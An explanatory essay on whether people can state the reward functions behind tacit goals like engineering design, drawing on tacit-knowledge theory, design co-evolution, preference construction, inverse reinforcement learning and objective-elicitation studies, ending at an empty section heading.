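# Whether people can describe the reward functions behind tacit goals such as engineering design

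## The claim, and what it would take to test it

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone wants more. Engineers use such rules to set goals for machines. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. In design optimisation, a program varies the shape or material of a part and keeps the versions that score best. Somebody has to supply the rule in both cases, and although a video game already has a score, a bridge or a kitchen tap has no built-in equivalent.

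Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often assume that people cannot write down the reward function for a complicated task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective". They proposed training a model to learn the reward function from people's feedback instead.

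The proposal separates what to achieve from how to achieve it, and the claim concerns only the first. The proposal also assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Neither assumption requires anyone to write a good description. A person might judge designs well but describe their own standard badly, and the case for learning the reward depends heavily on that gap. Because the paper is a research agenda, it assumes the gap exists and does not measure it.

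Engineering design is a hard test of the claim because designers trade off many qualities at once and often recognise a good design before they can say why it is good.

### A reward function for a bracket

Take a metal bracket that holds a pump to a frame. The designer wants it light, cheap and slow to crack under repeated loading (engineers call this last quality fatigue life). Each of these is an objective, one thing that a person wants from a design. A computer cannot work with "light", so each objective needs an attribute, a measurable property that stands for it: kilograms, dollars, and the number of load cycles before a crack appears. The simplest reward function multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results:

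R = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

The x's are the attributes, and the w's are their weights. Each weight sets how much a change in its attribute counts relative to changes in the others.

Suppose the designer takes off 10 points per kilogram and 1 point per dollar, and adds 2 points per 100,000 cycles. An aluminium bracket that weighs 0.5 kg, costs $12 and lasts 300,000 cycles scores −5 − 12 + 6 = −11. A steel one that weighs 0.9 kg, costs $7 and lasts 600,000 cycles scores higher, at −9 − 7 + 12 = −4. If the pump is for an aircraft and the designer takes off 40 points per kilogram instead, aluminium scores −26 and steel −31. Aluminium scores higher whenever the penalty is above 27.5 points per kilogram. Stating the weights in the reward function therefore means stating exchange rates, such as whether saving a kilogram is worth $10 or $40.

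This is the easy version because the formula counts each extra kilogram as equally bad whatever the other attributes are, and it lets a low price make up for any flaw, but in practice a bracket that snaps within a week is unacceptable however cheap it is.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same formula for highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently give the weights for "driving well". They added in a footnote that the reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as maximising the driver's "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of things like the car's position and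 speed.

That footnote shows that describing a reward function involves several tasks. A person has to have a goal, list what matters, weight the items, find measures for them, and write it all in a form that a machine can optimise. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and very bad at another.

### What Polanyi and Collins meant by tacit

An older name for "implicit understanding" is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, began from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Here, knowledge is tacit when a person uses it in judging or acting but does not put it into words.

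Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole, such as a stroke in a ball game, by relying on many particulars they are not attending to, such as the grip on the bat. If the player looks at the bat, the stroke fails. In the familiar example of cycling, someone can ride well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

Riding a bicycle, though, is a poor example of a tacit goal. The cyclist cannot explain *how* to balance but can state the goal (stay upright, get to the shop) in half a sentence, and an engineer could turn it into a reward function without much trouble.

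Polanyi's examples of recognition are closer to the designer's case. People can recognize a familiar face, yet any description they give of it would fit millions of others. The British police of the time worked around this with a slide file of 550 facial features. A witness chose the closest eyes, lips and chin, and the police assembled a composite picture, which they used as one clue among others. A designer who picks out the good bracket from six is in the witness's position, because they struggle to describe the standard they are judging by. The slide file is also an early case of elicitation, meaning any procedure for drawing out what a person wants or knows. It helped witnesses who could not describe a face unaided to convey part of what they remembered by choosing from options.

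Polanyi thought people could replace some of their tacit knowing with explicit inference by turning their attention to the particulars, as motion studies do for manual skills. But he thought such studies always left something out, since the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the pieces together.

Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, complained that Polanyi tended to mystify the subject. Collins is a sociologist who had studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it unsaid:

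- Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the listener needs to know.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as with balance on a bicycle. People could spell it out in principle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee".

Collins's examples of collective tacit knowledge concern standards for results, which is a problem for the hope that designers could state their goals but simply have not. He argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist who took a baseball bat to an opponent's skull would achieve the goal "defeat your opponent", but nobody in the sport would accept it as a proper move. A sceptic can reply that industrial bakeries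 do write down tolerances for weight, height and colour, and people buy the bread. Collins also allows that some future genius might explain the social and make collective tacit knowledge explicit too.

He also observes that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them, and that they mostly occur together. Much of what the laser builders had to pick up in person turned out to be relational. So when a designer says "I can't explain it, I just know", that is weak evidence about whether an explanation is possible, and someone has to try to get one to find out.

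### Three readings of "people cannot describe the goal"

The first possibility is that designers could state the criteria they leave out but haven't done so yet. Donald Schön, who spent years studying how designers and other professionals think as they work, gave an example in an interview, *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Bennett, 1996). In the 1950s, developers at Gillette honed razor blades twice to make them sharper. This worked, but it also gave the blades more surface, which made them more prone to corrosion, and the researchers then found a silicone coating to protect them. Presumably nobody at Gillette had ever wanted a rusty blade, but corrosion became worth mentioning only when a change made it worse. If most of what designers leave out is like this, better elicitation (checklists, prompts, early prototypes) should recover it.

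A second reading is that nobody *can* describe the reward function. Schön and his colleagues used to ask students to bring in an object they thought was well designed, and one student brought a sugar bowl. Asked why he liked it, he mentioned how it fitted his hands, its sculptural form, the ridges, the place for the spoon and the tight lid. Schön thought these attributes were "not necessarily central" and that the student loved the bowl as a whole, then found attributes when he had to justify himself. If so, a reward function built from his answers would give high scores to bowls he would not want. This is only Schön's impression of a conversation, and checking it would mean showing the student other bowls with the same ridges and lid. But if Schön is right, more questions will not help much, and a machine would do better to learn from the student's choices.

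Alternatively, designers may have no settled goal to describe. Schön held that designers form "new appreciations and understandings" as they make each move. Winkelman (2017), in *The Practical Side of Engineering Design*, quotes an older account of practical deliberation in which ends and means shape one another and there is no such thing as *the* right alternative. On this view, an early description of the goal is more premature than mistaken. Learning the goal from the designer's judgements may not avoid this problem either, since early judgements come from the same half-formed standard.

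Leike and colleagues offer a small proof that bears on this last reading. If the set of all acceptable courses of action is not empty, then a suitable reward function exists, namely one that rewards the machine if and only if what it did belongs to the set. The proof is sound, but it doesn't help a person who has to write the rule. It also assumes that there is already a fact about what belongs in the set, which someone who takes the third reading denies.

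### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case against written reward functions for design comes out roughly like this:

1. The goal of a design task has many parts, and they interact.
2. Much of the standard by which a designer judges is tacit.
3. People cannot reliably state what is tacit.
4. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that searches for the design with the highest score, produces bad designs when it works from a faulty statement.
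5. So nobody should rely on a stated reward, the reward function that a person writes down or says.

Few people would dispute that design goals have many interacting parts. Schön made the strong claim that no move in a design has only the consequences the designer intended. But a goal can have many parts without any of them being tacit. For example, the specification for an aircraft can contain thousands of requirements, all in writing.

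The second premise has less support than one might expect. Winkelman collected 32 excerpts that use the word "practical", mostly from engineering-design writing, and sorted them by the values behind the word. One group concerns knowledge that people live and use but find difficult to articulate. These excerpts are good evidence of how writers on design talk about expertise, but they don't show how much a particular designer could say under patient questioning. By contrast, a nuclear-industry manager in the same collection describes the engineer as someone who has worked with explicit costs and benefits since the first day of engineering school.

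The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the theorists of tacit knowledge support less than their reputation suggests. Polanyi allowed that attending to the particulars makes some of them explicit, and Collins thinks that people can in principle spell out two of his three kinds of tacit knowledge. The argument can survive this because it needs only the weaker claim that designers do not manage to spell out their tacit knowledge with the time and methods they actually have. That claim is empirical, so reflecting on examples such as bicycle riding cannot settle it.

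Leike and colleagues explain that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of the result, the optimiser may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. A bracket whose reward function has no term for repair may end up with bolts that no spanner can reach. But some faults do no damage. In the bracket example, a designer who says 10 points per kilogram when the true figure is 25 still gets the steel bracket, which is the right choice. Premise 4 therefore needs to be about faults big enough to change the choice, and that threshold depends on how many designs the optimiser can search.

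Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because people can revise a reward function. Abbeel and Ng reported, from their own work with robots and from conversations with engineers in industry, that people often tweak a reward function by hand until the machine behaves as they want. A bad first draft does little harm if someone can find and fix its errors in time. But they also thought that the difficulty of specifying rewards by hand kept reinforcement learning out of many applications, so revision takes effort. Whether people "should not rely on" their own descriptions also depends on the alternatives. One alternative is a reward model, which a machine learns from people's judgements, but it inherits any flaws in those judgements.

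### Four tests of a description

"Reliably" in premise 3 has to mean something that a researcher can check. There are at least four things it could mean.

A description might be *complete*, meaning that it covers everything that matters to the person. Leike and colleagues ask for this when they write that a breakdown of an evaluation into parts has to be exhaustive. Completeness is awkward to test because the researcher needs a longer list to compare against, perhaps from other designers or from the same designer after some prompting. The researcher can find omissions this way but can't prove that none remain.

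A person's description of their reward function might be *stable*, meaning they give the same answer when asked again a month later. This is easy to test, but stability alone is weak evidence that the description is accurate, because Polanyi's cyclist with the wrong theory of balance could repeat that theory for years.

A stated reward function might *predict the person's own choices*. To test this, a researcher can compare the weights a designer states with fitted weights, the ones that best reproduce the designer's choices in a statistical model, or simply check whether the stated reward function ranks highest the designs that the designer picks. Polanyi cites a laboratory experiment that shows how a description can fail this test. Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when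 those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. In a related experiment by other researchers, some subjects did consciously avoid the shocks. Neither experiment is much like engineering, but the first shows that people can respond correctly to a cue and misreport which cue it was.

Finally, the description might *give good results when a machine optimises it*. This test matters most for alignment, and it takes the most work, because someone has to run the optimiser and then judge what it produces.

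Researchers test this claim in different ways, often without noting the difference. Some count the objectives that people forget, which tests completeness but doesn't measure weights. Others compare stated weights with fitted ones, which tests prediction. They usually draw up the list of attributes themselves, so the designer can't leave one out. One study can therefore find that people are bad at describing what they want, and another can find the opposite, without the two results conflicting.

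The tests can come apart in surprising ways. Prediction can be too easy: with only the two brackets to choose from, any designer who puts a kilogram anywhere below 27.5 points predicts the same choice. Good results, for their part, do not require the right weights at all, as Abbeel and Ng showed with a short piece of algebra. Under the linear formula, the expected reward from a way of driving is w·μ, where w is the list of weights and μ lists how much of each attribute that way of driving can expect to accumulate, with later moments counting for less. Suppose a machine finds a way of driving whose μ lies within a small distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weights of total length at most 1,

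|w·μ(machine) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(machine) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The machine therefore does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, whatever it is. Abbeel and Ng point out that their method need not recover the expert's true weights. But the guarantee depends on someone having listed the right attributes, or nearly the right ones, before the machine starts.

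## Whether designers have a settled goal before they design

All four tests compare a designer's description with a longer list, an earlier answer, a set of choices or a verdict on the finished product. The comparison is fair only if the designer wanted the same thing on both occasions. Suppose a designer says in March that low weight matters most, then picks the heavier bracket in June. They may have described their goal badly, or they may have described it well and later changed it, in which case a better questionnaire in March would not have helped.

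### Ill-structured and wicked problems

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973), an economist and a founder of AI research, used house design as an example of an ill-structured problem because the architect begins without a definite criterion for judging a proposed house. A sliding-block puzzle, by contrast, has a starting position, a finishing position and a list of legal moves, so anyone can check a proposed solution.

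Simon held that the boundary between design and puzzle-solving is vague and fluid. He argued that any problem will look ill-structured to a solver that works one step at a time while drawing on a very large memory of things that might matter. An architect, for example, can't think about drainage, the budget and the client's bad knee all at once. Drawing a staircase reminds the architect of the knee, and the house then needs a bedroom on the ground floor. On Simon's account, the criterion was already in the architect's memory or files, and he saw no reason why AI systems would need new kinds of concepts to handle such problems.

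This should encourage anyone who hopes for a written reward function, since a thorough enough search could find the criteria before the drawing starts. But the architect has little reason to think of the knee until the design includes a staircase.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber took a more pessimistic view in the same year. They described problems in public planning, such as poverty, crime and the routes of motorways, as wicked. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what a planner needs to know about it depends on which solution the planner has in mind. It also has no stopping rule, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Part of the difficulty is that members of the public want different things and will never agree on what counts as better. An engineer designing a bracket alone doesn't face that disagreement, but the engineer's problem could still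 depend on the solution being considered, and researchers can observe whether it does.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

Kees Dorst, a Dutch design researcher, complained that his field had called design problems ill-structured or even wicked but had said little more about them. In *Creativity in the design process* (2001), he and Nigel Cross had already studied recordings of nine industrial designers with between 5 and 20 years of experience, all from design consultancies. Each designer had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. An experimenter had information sheets on topics such as client interviews and a passenger survey, and handed one over only when the designer asked about its topic.

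The designers treated the brief as open to change. In the 26th minute, one of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. He then realized that the toilets were already a kind of disposal system, and asked how they worked. He was shocked to learn that they were just holes that opened onto the rails. He found this ugly and primitive, made changing the toilets a goal too, and began to sketch a container that would suck in litter and compress it. Then he asked to talk to the railway company about his reading of the assignment.

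Another designer widened his task and then narrowed it. In the 20th minute he noticed that the brief asked for a litter *system*, so he also had to work out how to get the litter out of the train. Later he stopped working on the emptying method and kept the existing one, and then he gave up an idea for building the bin into the seat because time was short.

Dorst and Cross use co-evolution, a model from earlier work on design software, to describe what they observed. The designer finds some structure in the problem and uses it to shape part of a solution. That partial solution changes how the designer sees the problem, and the designer goes back and forth between the two until they fit. Dorst and Cross conclude that creative design is not "a matter of first fixing the problem" and then looking for a solution.

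The first episode is better evidence for unsettled goals than the second. The second designer presumably would still have liked a bin in the seat, and only lacked the time. The first designer proposed a hole in the floor shortly before the idea of one disgusted him, and a reward function he wrote in the 26th minute could easily have given his proposal a high score. But his disgust came so quickly that he probably disliked filth on railway lines already and hadn't connected it with the task. Simon's account would cover that case. We can't tell from a recording of someone thinking aloud whether a value is new or is an old one that has just become relevant.

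Other results from the study suggest that the goals were more settled than the word "co-evolution" implies. Newspapers made up 40% of the litter in the bins, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway wanted to recycle. All nine designers put these facts together and decided to collect newspapers separately, as had all 21 students in an earlier study with the same brief. Each of the nine thought the idea was original. Five design teachers from Delft scored the nine concepts independently, and their overall scores agreed fairly well, with a reliability coefficient of 0.71 (1 would mean perfect consistency). So designers who had each read the task differently still produced work that judges could rank by a roughly shared standard, although the judges all taught in the same faculty.

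That study had a small sample of nine people in a laboratory, and its brief was deliberately open. A later study, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, found that co-evolution episodes also occurred regularly in design teams, often at the team leader's prompting. But Crilly (2021) remarked in *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* that the idea had "somehow escaped critical review" despite its influence.

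Engineers have a practical reason to rework a design problem, because doing so can remove a conflict between objectives. *Manipulating the design space to resolve trade-offs* (Nickel, Duimering and Hurst, 2022) points out that optimisation methods assume a fixed formulation of the problem. If no bracket for hanging a pump from a frame is both light enough and cheap enough, an optimiser can only find the least bad compromise, but an engineer may stand the pump on the floor instead. A reward function that scores weight, cost and load cycles can't credit that solution unless somebody thought to include designs with no bracket. Circumstances outside the drawing, such as an existing supplier contract or a certification rule, can also create conflicts between objectives that the designer had no way to foresee when stating the goal.

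### Preferences that people form when asked

Paul Slovic and other psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when a question calls for one, instead of recalling one they already had. Around 1970, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that many people choose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but set a higher minimum selling price on the unlikely one. A reward function fitted to their choices would rank the gambles in the opposite order from one fitted to their prices, and there is no obvious reason to call either ranking the person's real preference.

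Erin MacDonald, an engineer, brought this idea into product design. In *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007) gave 217 buyers of paper towels one of three versions of an online survey. In each version, people chose between towels that differed in quilting, pattern, packaging and recycled content. Version A left out how absorbent, soft and strong the towels were. Version B described every towel as average on all three. In version C, those three qualities also varied between towels.

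The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to each version. A towel's value v is the sum of the values of its features, and the chance that someone picks towel j is

P(j) = exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_k)

where the sum runs over all the towels on offer. The fitted value of quilting was +1.36 in version A, +0.65 in version B and +0.46 in version C, and the lack of quilting got the same figure with a minus sign. If shops sold every possible combination of features, quilted towels would take about 94% of the market by the first set of values, 79% by the second and 72% by the third.

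MacDonald and colleagues read this as a sign that customers construct their preferences, but shoppers with a completely settled goal would behave the same way if they wanted a towel that soaks up spills and had learned from years of advertising that quilted towels do. Quilting was the best clue available in version A, and nobody needed a clue in version C. The researchers' own terms fit this explanation, since they call absorbency the "crux" attribute and quilting the "sentinel" attribute that signals it.

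Even so, the result complicates any attempt to write down weights. The value of quilting fell by about two-thirds when absorbency was added to the list, so a weight for quilting is meaningful only alongside a particular set of other attributes. An optimiser using the version A values would quilt every towel, and making towels absorbent would not raise its score.

The study compared separate groups of people, so it did not show that any individual was inconsistent, though fitting the three versions separately described the choices significantly better than fitting them together. It also studied customers, and MacDonald and colleagues left the question of how designers construct their own preferences to future research. Their 2009 paper, *How can behavioral decision theory contribute to product design?*, whose abstract appears in Gonzalez, extends the argument. It covers three common methods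 for learning what users want and reports, among other things, that people find it easier to imagine a feature delighting them than to imagine needing it. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *The Construction of Preference in Engineering Design and Implications for Green Products*, suggests that inconsistency is most likely for products that are both psychologically and functionally complex. Many engineered products fit that description, but a bracket inside a machine is probably not psychologically complex.

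Even if people build their preferences on the spot, some ways of building them may be better than others. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that preference elicitation needs a set of standards, which they likened to a building code. On that view, a careful interview could help someone form a more considered goal, but interviewers shouldn't expect it to uncover one that already existed.

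### When a reward function can represent a preference

A reward function can represent a person's preferences over a finite list of designs, whether those preferences are old or new, only if they meet two conditions. The person must be able to compare any two designs (counting "equally good" as a comparison), and the comparisons must not run in a circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible.

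Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, name two main assumptions behind attempts to infer what people want. The first is that people have at least a partial ordering of outcomes. The second, which covers uncertain results, is that people prefer the gamble with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. A partial ordering allows for pairs that a person can't compare, such as a beautiful chair and a comfortable one. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each chair a number, so either one chair scores higher or they tie.

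Sometimes a designer's preferences are consistent, but the formula is too simple to represent them. For example, a designer might want the two bolts in a bracket to be both metric or both imperial, so that a mechanic needs only one set of spanners. A formula that scores each bolt separately and adds the scores can't represent this preference. The second bolt would have to score higher as metric when the first is metric, and higher as imperial when the first is imperial, but its score doesn't depend on the first bolt.

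David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that a similar problem affects reinforcement learning. For some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can capture the task. The usual remedy is to describe the situation more fully. In the example, the designer can add "number of spanner sets needed" as an attribute. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, likewise mention including a record of where a robot has been when it has to visit places in a certain order. So this kind of failure isn't evidence of a problem with the designer's goal, which one short sentence can express.

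### Many reward functions for the same choices

The opposite difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same choices. Doubling all the weights in the bracket formula, or adding 100 points to every design, leaves the ranking unchanged. If all the weights are zero, every bracket ties for first place, so the formula is consistent with anything the designer chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that try to infer rewards from behaviour, one in economics and one in machine learning, and reports that both face this problem.

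Researchers get around it by adding assumptions. An early method in machine learning picked the reward function that puts the widest gap between the best action and the second best, which rules out the all-zero formula. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object that in some problems no such gap exists. They also allow for people who do not always choose what they like best. For a single choice between designs, their assumption amounts to

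P(choose a) = exp(η·R(a)) / Σ exp(η·R(b))

where the sum runs over the designs on offer and η measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. The formula contains only the product η·R. Doubling R and halving η therefore changes no prediction, which is harmless enough. But flipping the sign of both changes no prediction either. The same choices fit a designer who likes strong brackets and usually picks them, and a designer who likes weak brackets and usually picks the wrong one.

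Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis exclude the second designer by restricting η to positive values. This is a sensible assumption about people, but no record of choices could have established it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the ambiguity.

The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite work on Google Maps that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Drivers choose between similar roads every day, so a formula fitted to their past choices will mostly be applied to similar ones. When a designer changes material or moves the pump to the floor, the choice is outside the range of past ones, and reward functions that fit those past choices can rank the new options differently.

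This means there is no single correct formula that a designer's description of their goal must match. Two designers could write down quite different weights and both accurately describe their own choices so far.

### A settled goal that no reward function serves

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that a person can have a perfectly clear goal and still have no suitable reward function to give the machine. They describe the goal as a set of expectations, each of which limits how often the machine should be in certain situations, with later visits counting for less. For example, "never enter the unsafe state" becomes a limit of zero. The person then chooses a reward function that, given how they picture the machine and its surroundings, would lead to behaviour that meets every expectation. The reward function is misspecified if some behaviour that maximises it in the real world fails to meet at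 least one expectation.

In one example, a machine can press one of two switches. One takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and after that it can do nothing more. The supervisor wants the safe state but wrongly believes that the left switch leads there. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor must therefore favour the left switch, and the machine will press it and end up in the unsafe state. A reward function that favours the right switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake, so no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and leads to the safe state.

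The proof depends on rewarding the press of a switch. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, one reward would work in both worlds, because the machine would learn which switch led there. This suggests that engineers should reward results and leave the means open, but that is hard to do. Someone who rewards thick walls in a bracket because they usually last longer is in the supervisor's position, since thick sections of a casting cool slowly and can trap pores where cracks start. The shoppers who valued quilting did much the same. Engineers estimate even fatigue life from a test or simulation that stands in for years of use.

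Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the machine should try to meet the person's expectations, which carry over from one world to the other, and should detect when it cannot. They explain that people don't give it a full list of expectations because the list could be enormous and because people leave out whatever they believe to be impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

### Stable goals with unsettled details

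The two-switch example suggests the best defence of settled goals, which is that people can be wrong or change their minds about the means while their goal stays the same. The supervisor was wrong about the switches but did want safety, and the designer with the hole in the floor wanted a clean train throughout. Similarly, the people who commission a bridge may change their minds about its materials, shape and number of lanes while always wanting it to be safe and affordable.

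An experiment gives this defence some support. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) asked 353 people recruited online, who were not professional designers, to design chairs by adjusting 15 features such as leg type, colour and material. After a practice round, each person spent about five minutes designing chairs to be "cheerful", "dependable" or "unique", depending on their group. They then continued with the same goal for about five more minutes, but now saw a score from 0 to 100 after every change. The instructions let them decide how to use the score.

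For about half of the participants, the score measured how closely a chair resembled the chairs that 120 other people had made for the same goal. For each adjustable feature, the researchers estimated a typical value μ and a spread σ. Apart from constants, each slider set to x lowers a chair's score by (x − μ)²/2σ², and a menu option scores higher the more people chose it. The score is therefore an additive reward function, estimated from people's designs rather than written by anyone. Features on which people agreed closely have a small σ, so they carry more weight. The other participants saw a score of the same form, but with random targets that differed for each person and were unrelated to the goal.

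Both groups reported consulting the score about equally often, but people with the meaningful score reached values 8.4 points higher, on average, than people with the random one. When the researchers rescored the random-score group's chairs by the goal-based measure, the chairs did better than they had on the random score. Nath and colleagues infer that people kept their own sense of the goal and used the score only where it helped.

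The result is suggestive, but the rescoring has a weakness. The goal-based measure gives higher scores to chairs that resemble those ordinary people make, so the participants, who were ordinary people themselves, might have done better on it than on random targets even if they had forgotten the goal entirely. Scoring the cheerful chairs by the dependable standard would be a better test. The rounds also came in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the changes. Ten minutes is also a short time for a goal to drift.

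The result for "unique" is more damaging to the idea that a stable goal is enough. People with the goals "cheerful" and "dependable" found the meaningful score more helpful than the random one, but people with the goal "unique" did not. Their meaningful score went up as a chair came closer to what everybody else had thought was unique, which is nearly the opposite of the instruction. Everyone in that group had a one-word goal and, as far as anyone can tell, kept it, but the goal didn't determine what to measure.

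The goal of a "safe, affordable bridge" is also incomplete. It rules out unsafe or unaffordable designs but leaves thousands of candidates that differ in cost, lifespan, noise and the number of houses in the way. To choose among them, an optimiser needs a reward function that specifies how much extra risk would justify saving a million dollars, and the people who want the bridge may never have considered that question. If they can answer it only after comparing two candidate bridges, nobody could have written the reward function at the start, even though the goal of a safe, affordable bridge never changed.

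## Listing everything that matters

A designer who can't choose between two bridges until both are drawn may still be able to list what matters about a bridge. The list comes before any weighting, because an objective left out of a reward function in effect has a weight of zero. Researchers have measured how complete people's lists are, though mostly with business students rather than engineers.

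### Half of the objectives go missing

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. Participants then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the objectives they had written to the items they had ticked. One written objective could match several items, so someone who had written "career" could match it to both a better CV and useful contacts. Any ticked item without a match counted as an objective the person had missed. Finally, participants ranked or rated the ticked items by importance.

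| Average per person | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing an MBA programme (past) | Choosing an MBA programme (past) | Choosing a summer internship (current) |
| People with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| On the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| People who missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

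In all three studies, people left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. 10% of people in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2 missed the objective they later ranked first. The students in Study 3 had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but their lists were no more complete.

Keeney, a decision analyst, had seen something similar at Seagate, a maker of disk drives. In 1995 he began helping the company merge about a dozen software firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders, employees and their own ambitions. He then sent each a written list of what they had said and invited changes. The combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14, or 36%. Nine executives had mentioned sustaining growth, but only one had mentioned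 being a good corporate citizen.

The executives agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted. Bond and colleagues don't report what each executive thought of the 25 or so objectives he or she hadn't mentioned. The 36% is therefore the share of the company's goals that one executive brought up, and that executive may not have forgotten all the rest.

### Whether the master list invites agreement

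Few students would deny wanting an internship where they meet interesting people, and ticking a box takes no effort. Perhaps the master list suggested objectives that people hadn't already had, and the numbers greatly overstate how many they had missed.

Some results count against this. People ticked only about half the items on each master list, so they weren't agreeing to everything. In Study 1, the people with the shortest lists didn't recognise more missed objectives than the others, as they would have if they had been lazy the first time. The matching was also generous. One student decided that having multicultural coworkers covered the chance to interact with senior managers, which made that student's list look more complete than it was.

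The importance judgements are stronger evidence. In Study 2 people circled their ten most important objectives, then ranked those ten by email about a week later. The delay would have made it harder to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves, and so harder to favour them. The missed objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and the others 5.1, a small difference on a scale of ten. But the delay could reduce this bias only in the ranking, because people had chosen their ten straight after the matching.

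In Study 3, students rated their objectives several days after the ticking, from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). As checks, the researchers added a bogus objective that no student had mentioned (the chance to mentor other employees) and a baseline objective that only five students had ticked (better communication skills). The bogus objective averaged 2.9 and the baseline 4.7. The missed objectives averaged 6.8, much closer to the 7.4 for objectives that students had listed unaided.

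So the students didn't rate everything highly, but we don't know how many would have ticked the bogus objective, because it wasn't on the master list. A better test would include several plausible but irrelevant objectives on the list and count how many students tick them.

None of these checks can distinguish a forgotten objective from a new one. If people partly construct their preferences when a question calls for them, a student may have started to care about meeting senior managers only when they read about it. The students' eventual choices could have helped settle this, since objectives that mattered all along should have influenced which internships they took. Bond and colleagues didn't track those choices, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. The finding that people miss important objectives looks solid, but the exact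 figure of a half is less reliable.

### Fundamental and means objectives

A reward function can leave out some objectives without harm. Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. For a student who takes courses only to earn more, learning is a means objective and salary is a fundamental one, but another student may want the learning itself. An interviewer can usually tell which kind an objective is by asking why it matters.

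In the bracket example, long fatigue life is close to a fundamental objective, and thick walls are a means to it. A designer who forgets to mention thick walls loses little, because a reward for load cycles already encourages whatever thickness helps. Rewarding both can produce a needlessly heavy bracket. Suppose an extra millimetre of wall adds 0.1 kg, which loses 1 point, and at first also adds 100,000 cycles, which earns 2 points. An optimiser will thicken the walls until the extra cycles earn fewer points than the added weight loses. If the designer also gives 3 points for each millimetre, the optimiser will keep thickening the walls long after this has stopped making the bracket last longer.

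For this reason, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, advise putting only fundamental objectives into a formula. In their example, a decision has 30 objectives, and five might enter the formal comparison of options. Means objectives are still useful earlier, because thinking about them suggests new designs. At least one procedure for designing reward functions builds on Keeney's method.

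The 2008 studies didn't separate fundamental objectives from means, because the same objective may be a means for one student and an end for another. Several items on the internship list, such as a better CV and good networking contacts, look like means to getting a job. The share of fundamental objectives that people miss is therefore unknown and could be well under half.

Language models have had trouble with the same distinction. Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six cases where decision analysts had already published careful lists. For the evacuation of large buildings, it produced 20 objectives, many of them means, and left out the risk to rescuers. Telling it to give only fundamental objectives made little difference. Keeney thought both of its lists for this case were "better than most individuals could create", but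 he wouldn't have used either to evaluate options. GPT-4o Mini was a small model even then, and its lists for two other cases improved when Simon and Siebert combined step-by-step guidance with an expert critique.

### Which prompts help

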